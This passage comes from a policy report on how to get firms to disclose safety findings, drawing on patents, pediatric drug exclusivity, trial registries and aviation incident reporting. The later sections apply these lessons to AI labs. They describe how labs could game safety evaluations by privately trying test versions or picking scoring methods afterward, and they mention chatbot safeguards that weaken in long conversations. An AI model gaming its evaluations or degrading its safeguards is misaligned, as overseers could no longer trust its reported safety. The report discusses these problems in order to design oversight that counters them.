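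The orders withheld patent rights as well as information, so Gross's results cannot isolate the effect of secrecy. The contractors could ask permission to show secret inventions to trusted suppliers. If that is why their patents showed no detectable loss, confidential sharing among AI labs might preserve much of the benefit of publication. But the contractors also had a government customer, which may explain the difference just as well.

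These studies count patents and citations. They give good evidence that disclosure helps other inventors, but they do not measure whether anyone's products became safer. The effect would also have to come faster in AI, where a lab can release several models in the 18 months before a patent application becomes public.

### When openness suits the company

Disclosure can benefit the company that discloses. *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (Boot and Vladimirov, 2024) describes two companies with similar technologies that can either compete directly or quietly avoid competing. Each would like to cooperate but worries that the other will cheat, and neither can clearly see what the other is doing. Patent applications give both companies a shared record of where each is heading, which makes cheating easier to spot and helps cooperation last longer.

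This works for improvements to existing technology, but not for a breakthrough that would put the rival out of business, because companies that earn more from their existing technology have less reason to pursue one. In the model, companies with moderately good prospects of a breakthrough choose secrecy, because their staff work harder on it if they know the company can't rely on an arrangement with its rival.

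Boot and Vladimirov tested this with the 1999 law. The companies most affected by the law began to write more about cooperation, relative to competition, in their annual reports. Their markups rose, and a larger share of their patents covered non-disruptive improvements. Customers may have paid for the cooperation through the higher markups.

If this model holds for AI, labs will probably be most willing to share a safety technique when it solves a common problem without threatening any lab's lead. Disclosing such a technique could do little harm to a lab's competitive position, or even improve it, so the government might need to offer little in return. A technique that also makes an AI system much more capable is closer to a breakthrough, and labs would be more likely to hide it.

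Patents can also make it easier for a company to let its scientists publish. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models the negotiation between a company that wants to protect its work and scientists who want to publish it. Scientists value publication enough to accept lower pay for it, and a patent can protect the company after a paper comes out. Stronger patent protection may therefore lead to more openness, which would help explain why pharmaceutical companies' scientists publish so much, since patents are strong in that industry. AI researchers also like to publish, so a lab might let them publish more if something other than patents protected its lead.

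Publication can attract buyers too. Hegde and Luo (2018) found in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* that the 1999 law brought biomedical licensing deals forward by about 10 months on average. A lab that hoped to sell a testing method to other labs would have a similar reason to publish it, if it could still charge them for using it.

### Longer patents without new safety data

Inventors usually apply for a patent before anyone has fully tested the invention, so the patent contains little safety information. Drug companies learn most of this information later, in trials whose results they submit to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1984, the law has let them extend a patent by up to five years to make up for time spent on development and FDA review. Morten calls this a second bargain in which the public gets almost nothing, because companies disclose essentially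 no new information in return.

One extension, on a group of Gilead's HIV drugs, lasted from 2022 to 2025 and brought the company an estimated $10 billion in extra profit. In theory, applicants have a duty to disclose important information, but Morten describes the duty as vague and toothless, and the patent office has apparently never enforced it.

Morten proposes that companies should get a patent extension only if they publish some of the safety and effectiveness data they have given to the FDA. One example is lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. After deaths that the drug may have caused, researchers at several universities sought unpublished safety data, but the FDA and the manufacturer, Eisai, declined to share it. Eisai had applied for a patent extension, and under Morten's rule it would have had to publish data to get one.

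The proposal has an advantage over most disclosure bargains because the government would attach a condition to a benefit companies already receive instead of giving them a new one. A government that buys AI systems or gives labs access to public computing facilities could do the same.

### Six extra months for testing drugs in children

The closest precedent for rewarding safety research with exclusivity is a US program for children's medicine. Doctors have often had to give children drugs that companies had tested only in adults. Children are usually a small market and trials with them are difficult, so companies had little commercial reason to find out whether children needed a different dose or had worse side effects.

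In 1997, Congress offered drug companies six more months of protection from generic competition if they studied their drugs in children. The FDA sends the company a written request for specific studies, which the company can refuse. If the company carries out the studies and its reports meet the terms of the request, the FDA adds six months to the patents and other exclusive rights that still protect the drug's active ingredient. The extension also covers sales to adults, which usually bring in most of the revenue.

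A company earns the six months of exclusivity whether or not the drug turns out to work in children. This removes much of the incentive to avoid testing that Polinsky and Shavell described. The written request also stops companies from choosing only the easy questions.

Li and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*, compared what companies spent on the trials with what they earned from the extra six months of exclusivity. Returns varied widely and were usually much larger than the cost of the trials, though not every company came out ahead. They varied because the reward depends on how well the drug sells, not on how much children need the study. A best-selling drug for adults brings a large reward even if few children take it. An older drug with no exclusivity left brings none, and in 2002 Congress set up public funding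 to study such drugs. Patients and insurers pay for the reward because they wait six months longer for cheaper generic versions.

The original bargain required companies to report their results to the FDA but not to publish them. *Peer-Reviewed Publication of Clinical Trials Completed for Pediatric Exclusivity* (Benjamin et al., 2006) found that fewer than half of the studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The public had paid for research that most doctors could not read in journals, although some of it reached them through changes to drug labels.

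Congress partly fixed this by requiring the FDA to disclose more. The 2002 law required the agency to publish summaries of its medical and pharmacological reviews of the studies. A 2007 law required it to publish the reviews themselves, and required drug labels to describe the results even when a study was inconclusive or showed that the drug did not work in children. Doctors then no longer had to depend on companies to publish the results.

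The program shows that companies will do safety research in return for exclusivity. It is less clear how much of that research the program caused, because a 2003 law let the FDA require pediatric studies of many new drugs. The FDA now uses both approaches.

### Vouchers for faster review

The priority review voucher is the best-known regulatory credit. Economists at Duke University proposed it in 2006 to encourage work on tropical diseases, whose patients are mostly too poor to make new drugs profitable. Congress adopted the idea in 2007. A company that wins approval for a qualifying drug receives a voucher for faster FDA review of another drug, with a target of about six months instead of ten. The other drug must still meet the normal standards.

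The company can also sell the voucher, and some have sold for well over $100 million. A small company with no other product can therefore earn as much from a voucher as a large one, which is not true of pediatric exclusivity. Congress later extended vouchers to rare childhood diseases and to drugs against threats such as biological weapons. Both newer programs have expiry dates, and each has lapsed at least once. In 2025, the FDA started a separate voucher program for drugs that serve national priorities, but companies cannot sell these vouchers.

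The evidence that vouchers lead to new drugs is weak. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the voucher programs in 2020 and found few studies, and those showed little or no effect on drug development. Drug companies told the office that vouchers did influence their decisions, but they have an interest in keeping the programs.

One early voucher went to the company that brought miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis, to the US market. Doctors abroad had already used the drug for years, but the rules rewarded US approval, so the company qualified without having developed a new treatment. Congress tightened the rules in 2017 to require new clinical research. A credit for AI safety findings could go wrong in the same way if a lab could claim it for a result that was already public.

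### Rewards for AI safety findings

Patents suit few AI safety findings. A lab cannot patent an incident, such as its chatbot giving someone dangerous advice, because an incident is not an invention. Test methods and training techniques are closer to inventions, but US courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, and in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) the Supreme Court held that carrying out such an idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. A lab with a patent would also struggle to enforce it, because rivals train their models in private. Some AI laws let labs leave trade secrets out of what they publish, so secrecy often remains an easy alternative.

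A patent that held up would keep other labs from using the technique. The government could require the patent holder to license it cheaply, but a lower fee would mean a smaller reward. The pediatric program avoids this conflict because the exclusive right covers the drug, and any doctor can use the study's findings. AI has no obvious equivalent. Labs have no general right to exclude competitors from the chatbot market, so a government has nothing to extend by six months, and creating such a right would cost customers far more than most safety findings are worth.

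A regulatory credit could reward disclosure without restricting use of the technique or access to the market. The proposal for India's telecom companies would do this by making compliance easier. A government could go further by offering faster testing of a lab's next model or giving the lab some preference when buying AI systems.

Faster testing is valuable to labs only if they have to wait for a government test before they release a model. It should move a lab up the queue without making the test less thorough, because otherwise a lab could earn lighter scrutiny of a new model by admitting to problems with an old one. Preference in government procurement matters only to labs that want government customers, and it could leave agencies with a worse product.

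Another difficulty is that a flat credit would attract trivial reports first. If a lab gets a credit worth $12 million for reporting any near miss, it nets only $2 million from reporting a serious one that costs it $10 million in lost advantage, but nearly the full $12 million from reporting a trivial one that rivals would ignore.

For evaluation results, a regulator could issue written requests, as the pediatric program does. It might ask a lab to test how its chatbot responds to users in distress over several hundred messages, offer the credit whatever the result, and publish its own review. This would suit failures like the one OpenAI reported in August 2025. But nobody can request an incident in advance, so the regulator would have to judge the value of each incident report after receiving it, and the lab would have to decide whether to report without knowing what it would get in return.

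## Compliance studies of drug trial registries

A company that tests a drug several times can publish the favorable results and withhold the rest. This is one form of publication bias, the tendency for favorable results to be published more often than unfavorable ones. Medical journals and governments have tried to reduce it with trial registries, which are public databases where a trial's sponsor describes the study before knowing the results. The journals made registration a condition of publication. The US Congress required sponsors to report their results and authorized fines for those who did not. Researchers have measured how sponsors responded to each requirement.

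### The missing antidepressant trials

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the FDA's reviews of the same drugs. A company that wants approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, so the reviews also included unpublished trials. In total, the reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

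The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of them. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result, and only three were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, while the FDA considered 51% positive. The published data made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full data did, and 69% more effective in the worst case.

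Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The problem extends well beyond antidepressants, since *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples in 40 medical conditions, but its size varies. In *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, only four of 24 trials were unpublished, and the link between a trial's result and its publication was not statistically significant.

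The skeptical buyers in Milgrom's model treat silence as bad news, but doctors could not do this because they did not know that the missing trials existed.

### The journals' bargain

In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would publish only registered trials. From July 1, 2005, sponsors had to register a new trial before enrolling patients, and they had until September 13 to register trials already under way, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of a Japanese registry. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* reports that an entry had to state the hypothesis, the treatments compared, the outcomes the trial would measure and the target number of participants.

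This was a disclosure bargain without government involvement. The journals controlled publication, which sponsors wanted, and unlike the extra exclusivity for pediatric trials, it did not make anyone's medicine more expensive. Bhatt (2008) recalls in *Registration of clinical trials* that drug companies resisted at first because they feared registration would be burdensome and stifle competition.

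Most trial sponsors then complied quickly. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted entries in the main US registry before and after the September 13 deadline. The total rose by 73% in under five months, from 13,153 to 22,714, with most of the increase in the weeks around the deadline. Among trials that tested a treatment, entries from companies rose from 2,064 to 4,734, and entries from universities, foundations and similar bodies rose from 273 to 4,825.

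A 1997 law already required sponsors to register some trials of drugs for serious diseases, but only those that needed the FDA's permission to test a new drug. Company entries for trials outside that category rose from 77 to 1,348, which the law cannot explain. Part of the rise was a one-time backlog that sponsors had to clear. New entries in the Japanese registry peaked similarly in September 2005, then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years.

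Many of the new entries were poor. The most useful item is the primary outcome, the measure the sponsor will use to judge whether the treatment worked. The journals required it, but companies could skip it in the registry's software, and they left it blank in 24% of their new entries. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. Disclosure of drug names did improve. In May, 91% of Merck's drug trials had a vague description instead of the drug's name or code, and by October fewer than 1% did.

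Journals have also been lax in enforcing their own registration rule, and many still publish trials that sponsors registered late or never. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials with primary completion dates between 2014 and 2017 and found that researchers had registered 64% of them in advance.

A more basic limit was that the bargain covered a trial's existence but not its result. Sponsors register so that they can publish in the journals if the result is good, but they may no longer want to publish if it is bad.

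### The law's command

In 2007, Congress required sponsors of many trials to post their results on the registry within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. Sponsors and researchers disagreed for years about which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled most of these disputes and let the FDA fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each missing report.

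DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify whose results were due under the rule by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials (40.9%), and had reported results, on time or late, for 63.8%. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

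After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time as universities and other non-government sponsors. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. Sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report than those with few, which suggests that much of the failure came from weak administration rather than a wish to hide bad news. Large AI labs might therefore comply better than the average trial sponsor. But once a trial was overdue, companies were less likely than other sponsors to report it, so some may have chosen not to.

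DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by then, but they found no record that it had imposed any. The agency told them it aimed for voluntary compliance.

More recent figures are only slightly better. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers. On March 30, 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. As of July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of formal notices and penalties listed eight notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. The agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). European regulators have also started to enforce their own reporting rules (GMJ News, 2026, *European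 regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules*).

The FDA's formal notices seem to work when it sends them. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, counted only five at the time of its review but called them "highly successful in yielding compliance". Enforcement has lacked a penalty that sponsors expect to pay, although a registry makes a missing report almost certain to be detected. Anyone can look up an overdue trial, and researchers at Oxford publish a running list.

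Even so, the law probably had some effect. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers trials on the same registry, almost none of which were subject to the US law. About 90% of those past the deadline had no results on the registry, compared with 36% of the trials subject to the law in DeVito and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough, because British universities may have published their results elsewhere and differ from US sponsors in many other ways.

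Companies also report more when the FDA has asked them for a particular study. The agency approves some drugs on the understanding that the company will do further studies. Companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of these drugs and published most of the results, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026).

### Did published results become more honest?

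Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated Turner's earlier antidepressant study with four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 unfavorable trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs, counted the same way. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 on a standard scale. On that scale, the full data put the benefit at 0.31 for the older drugs and 0.24 for the newer ones.

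The study also lists which trials had a registry number. Of the eight unfavorable trials with a number, journals accurately reported six, and the other two appeared only in a combined article with a positive message. Of the seven unfavorable trials without a number, journals accurately reported one and never published the other six. This pattern is consistent with registration making trials harder to hide. But the numbers are small, and the unregistered trials were probably older, so a general change in company habits could also explain it. Turner and colleagues think the new policies played a major role, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have brought much of the improvement without them.

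*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found a more striking change in 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

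Researchers published nearly all large trials of this kind in both periods, so unpublished trials cannot explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers used to measure many things and then present the most successful one as the main result. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main result afterward, the share of apparent successes might have been about the same as before 2000.

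Kaplan and Irvin say that their study cannot show that registration caused the decline. They could rule out some other explanations. For example, about 60% of the trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods, so the decline did not come from a move away from placebo comparisons. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute had become directly involved in most of the trials. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the study cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000.

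The dates are another reason for caution. The registry opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had started before then, so their researchers registered them partway through. Two of those were published in 2000, so the researchers may already have known the results when they registered. Registration could still have discouraged researchers on some of the other 16 from switching outcomes at the end, but it cannot have influenced how they designed the trials.

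### Why the order matters

When registration works, it does so because the sponsor commits itself before it knows the result, when it still hopes for good news and has little reason to hide the trial. If the results are bad and the sponsor withholds them, outsiders can see that the trial took place and that its results are overdue. If an article appears, they can check whether the main outcome it reports is the one the sponsor registered.

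Once a trial is registered, a company with bad results can no longer pass for one that ran no test, as it can in Dye's model. The registry entry doesn't show what the missing result was, but a regulator or journalist can use it to work out what to ask for. DeVito and colleagues found 1,523 trials without reported results using only public records.

### Registering an AI safety evaluation

An AI lab could similarly write down in advance each step in testing a model for dangerous capabilities and responding to the results. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes how this usually works. The lab identifies a way in which the model could cause harm, chooses tasks that stand in for that harm, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the lab is supposed to act, for example by delaying release.

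In August 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations. Before it finished training its next model, a lab could register a plan to test for this failure by running 1,000 simulated conversations with users in distress, each 300 messages long. The primary outcome might be the share of conversations in which the model breaks a stated rule in the last 50 messages. The entry would name the model version, the scoring method, the failure rate that would delay the release and the deadline for publishing the results. If the lab's report then left out the failure rate or the number of messages, as OpenAI's post did, the omission would be obvious from the entry.

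The lab could not publish the test questions in advance, because they might end up in a model's training data or help someone misuse the model. It could instead give the full plan to a regulator and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone edited it. Researchers have already tried locking a plan in this way for *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), fixing their predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts before collecting any data on three leading models.

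*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. It reports a pre-registered study of how a model's measured safety changes with its scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools or work in several steps. The study found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. A lab that chooses its scoring method after seeing the model's answers can therefore influence the result, just as a heart researcher can by choosing a trial's outcome measure after seeing the data.

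### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks down

A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals, patients and ethics committees, so a company would struggle to run one in secret before registering it. An AI lab can run a safety test privately in an afternoon, so it could try several versions and register only one that the model passes. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing any one version because of the particular questions in it, a lab that tries 20 independent versions has a 64% chance of finding at least one that the model passes (1 − 0.95²⁰).

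*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried a partial solution, registering a test for models that do not exist yet. The researchers first ran their study on 14 released models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the final method and the rules for choosing future models, then applied the method to six models that came out later. This prevents outsiders from rehearsing on the models to be tested, but a lab building one of those models could still rehearse on it unless the lab registered before training had gone far. Even then, the lab could practice on earlier models that behave similarly.

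Labs also run far more tests than anyone could usefully register. A registry might cover only the tests a lab cites as evidence that a model is safe to release, but the lab could still run unregistered tests and cite none of the bad results. The confidential logs Ding proposes would help, because an overseer could compare the registered tests with everything the lab had run.

Plans also change during testing, sometimes for good reasons. A software bug may make a capable model look harmless, or a tester may find a better way to draw out a dangerous ability. A lab held to its first plan would then have to report a result it knew to be wrong. The registry could allow dated changes while keeping the original entry, and the lab could report the result under both plans. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports every departure from its plan, which is practical for one study but would be laborious for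 a lab that revises its tests every week.

Registration suits evaluation results, mainly those from planned tests that support a decision to release a model. It does not help with failures that nobody thought to test for, or with incidents, which a lab cannot register in advance.

AI labs also do not need journals, since they can publish on their own websites. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations, includes a question about whether the developers of a test publicly registered its design before building it. A lab that answers no loses nothing unless someone with leverage cares. A regulator, an insurer or a large customer could take the journals' place by refusing to count safety results from tests the lab had not registered first. A government that offered legal protection for published evaluations could set the same condition, and withdraw the protection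 if the lab had not published a result by the publication date.

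## Records of confidential reporting in aviation and medicine

Incidents cannot be registered in advance, so agencies depend on witnesses to report them. For fifty years, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, gives up some of its power to punish them.

### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other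 airlines. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Secret is safe* identifies the airline as United and reports that United had also told the FAA that the wording of clearances confused some of its crews. Linda Connell, a former director of NASA's reporting system, said that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".

The FAA first tried to collect reports itself. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency would not discipline anyone involved in a violation if one of them reported it within five days. The offer did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless flying, gross negligence or willful misconduct. Reporters who wanted anonymity had to ask for it in writing, and the FAA promised it only as far as the law allowed.

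According to Connell, the program had received no reports after six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive them. The FAA turned to NASA, which did aviation research and had no power to punish anyone, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

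The FAA had already offered generous protection in 1975, so having pilots report to NASA instead probably made much of the difference. NASA also designed a new system and worked to win the industry's trust, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing who received the reports. But pilots evidently had little trust in a promise of leniency when they had to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses.

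### What happens to a report

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current reporting procedure. A pilot who accidentally strays from an assigned altitude, for example, has 10 days to send NASA a report, which includes a strip with the pilot's name and contact details. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else can also file reports.

NASA first checks whether a pilot's report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes the report to the authorities with the pilot's name attached. Otherwise, an analyst may call the pilot for more detail. NASA then date-stamps the strip that carries the pilot's name and returns it without keeping a copy. Analysts delete everything else that could identify the people involved but keep the account of what happened. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others without naming anyone.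 NASA does not let its analysts work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

The FAA may still learn about the violation from another source, such as radar, and can record it against the pilot. But if the pilot produces the stamped strip, the agency will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent. It does not apply if the FAA has found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

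The pilot therefore has two protections. The FAA cannot base a penalty on the report or on information derived from it, a protection that resembles an evidentiary privilege. The waiver of the penalty itself is a safe harbor. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, written while he directed ASRS, Reynard considered the limit on use essential but thought a system could conceivably succeed without the waiver. The system continued to operate after the FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, following a dispute over whether reporters needed it, but nobody has tested what would happen without any waiver.

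The waiver is most useful to a pilot who expects the FAA to find out about a violation anyway. Air traffic computers can detect when an aircraft leaves its assigned altitude, which gives the pilot a strong reason to file. Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting predicts the same behavior. But according to AOPA, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with a violation, so many people file without needing the protection.

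NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 paperwork filing, estimated that it would receive up to 126,000 aviation reports a year, with airlines forwarding about 85% of them from their own reporting systems. Many of the reports NASA now receives are therefore ones that employees have already made to their employers. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

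### Denmark's law of 2001

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen 2007), a presentation by an official at the regulator. Fear of punishment also kept air traffic controllers from reporting cases in which aircraft came too close together. In 2000, the head of their association explained the problem on national television, and parliament took it up. People who reported incidents later regained confidentiality.

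The law that followed took effect in August 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that pilots, controllers and other license holders must report incidents and can be fined if they don't. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and disciplinary action, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who reveals a reporter's identity without permission commits an offense. An employer can still require retraining or remove someone from duty for safety reasons, but not as punishment.

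In the first year of Denmark's confidential reporting system, controllers filed 980 reports, up from 15 the year before, according to Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose much less, from 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the new reports concerned other, often less serious, events. Pilots' reports of operational problems rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark presented to an international conference.

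The law introduced protection and mandatory reporting together, so the increase in reports doesn't show how much protection alone achieved. The earlier fall is better evidence that confidentiality matters, because it came after the regulator had to release the reports' contents. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* also found that every organization that switched to confidential reporting received many more reports.

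Denmark also has some evidence that the reports made flying safer. In autumn 2002, the regulator began a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is wrongly on a runway, and found that they mainly involved leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year from 2001 to early 2007, so a general collapse in reporting does not explain the fall. But private pilots may have become less willing to report this mistake.

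### When employer, union and regulator share the reports

Many US airlines also have an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which a committee reviews reports from employees. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes a committee with one representative each from the airline, the employees (usually their union) and the FAA. All three must agree on whether to accept a report and what to do about it, which may mean retraining the employee. If they cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA's representative decides whether to accept the report.

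The FAA does not punish an employee whose report the committee has accepted, as long as the employee completes the corrective action. Reports involving crime, substance abuse or intentional falsification do not qualify. The committee can recommend changes to the airline's procedures. The airline may decline them, but the program keeps a record of the airline's reasons.

This arrangement lets an airline fix a problem quickly because it knows where the problem occurred, but employees have to trust their employer as well as the regulator. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) describes pilots withdrawing from their programs when that trust failed. Pilots at Delta left in December 2006 and returned only in January 2009. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways also left, although those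 at US Airways soon came back. Many pilots regarded extra training or flight checks as punishment. They also disagreed with airlines about whether an airline could discipline someone for a reported event that it had learned about independently.

The same audit found that protection could go too far. In January 2006, a mechanic in El Paso died while checking an engine for an oil leak as two pilots ran it. The pilots filed a report within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it. The FAA's representative on the committee, who had once flown for the same airline, later gave it confidential information about another inspector's complaint over the case. The pilots received warning letters. The auditors argued that such programs should not accept reports of accidents, because investigators would examine accidents anyway.

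They tried to find out whether other committees had accepted accidents, but confidentiality rules kept them from seeing the airlines' data, and the FAA had no national collection. In a similar bargain over AI incidents, the secrecy that persuades labs to report might also prevent anyone from checking whether a regulator protects cases that don't deserve it.

### What the number of reports cannot show

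A rise in reports may mean that more things are going wrong or that more people are willing to report them. The FAA warns that NASA does not verify most reports and that they represent only some of the events that occur, so researchers should not generally use them to measure trends. The reports are more useful for discovering hazards.

Monthly reports to a program for charter operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested that safety might have improved, that winter weather might have raised the January figure, or that people might have been reporting fewer of the problems they saw. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation treated the year's decline as an encouraging sign but planned to watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

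For the same reason, nobody knows how many accidents ASRS has prevented. NASA credits it with contributing to several safety measures, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical times. Better engines, navigation and training also made airliners safer, and no study can easily separate the effect of reporting from theirs.

### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

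ASRS mainly protects individuals, but a manufacturer may know about dangers that pilots cannot see. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The software contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

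The US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft, published in 2020, found that Boeing had withheld a test result from the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2017, Boeing also learned that an alert meant to warn pilots of conflicting sensor readings did not work on most of the aircraft, but it did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

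Boeing had commercial reasons to avoid drawing attention to the software. It was competing with Airbus and wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the new model without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

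American pilots had a trusted way to report problems, but they could not report on software they did not know about. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, and one captain then complained to NASA that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The day before the crash, another crew had the same malfunction on the same plane and landed safely. Their maintenance report left out important details, so the next crew did not get a full warning. A near miss also preceded the TWA 514 crash, but in the Lion Air case the manufacturer had information that would have helped explain the malfunction.

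The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) let manufacturers disclose apparent violations of FAA rules, but it did not lead Boeing to disclose its findings. AI labs are in a similar position, since they also run tests that users never see.

### Legal privilege for hospitals

Medicine is a closer comparison because hospitals, like AI labs, can face lawsuits from people they have harmed. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) presented reporting systems as a way both to learn from medical errors and to hold providers accountable. Congress focused on learning when it passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the Act, a hospital can send its reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organization, which collects them from many providers and looks for common problems. The Act keeps this material confidential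 and, with narrow exceptions, out of court.

The privilege does not cover a patient's original medical records. If a nurse gives the wrong dose, the patient's lawyers can still use the chart and question the nurse, but they cannot use the analysis that the hospital prepared for its patient safety organization.

The health department's inspector general found that by 2019, 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, worked with a patient safety organization. Nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. Besides privilege, a separate federal rule gave larger hospitals a reason to join if they wanted to serve patients on certain insurance plans.

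Privilege also has no effect on errors that staff never report. In 2012, the inspector general found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the missing cases, staff did not think they needed to report the event. Clearer definitions and training would address that better than legal protection. AI labs could have the same problem if engineers treat a model's strange behavior as an ordinary bug.

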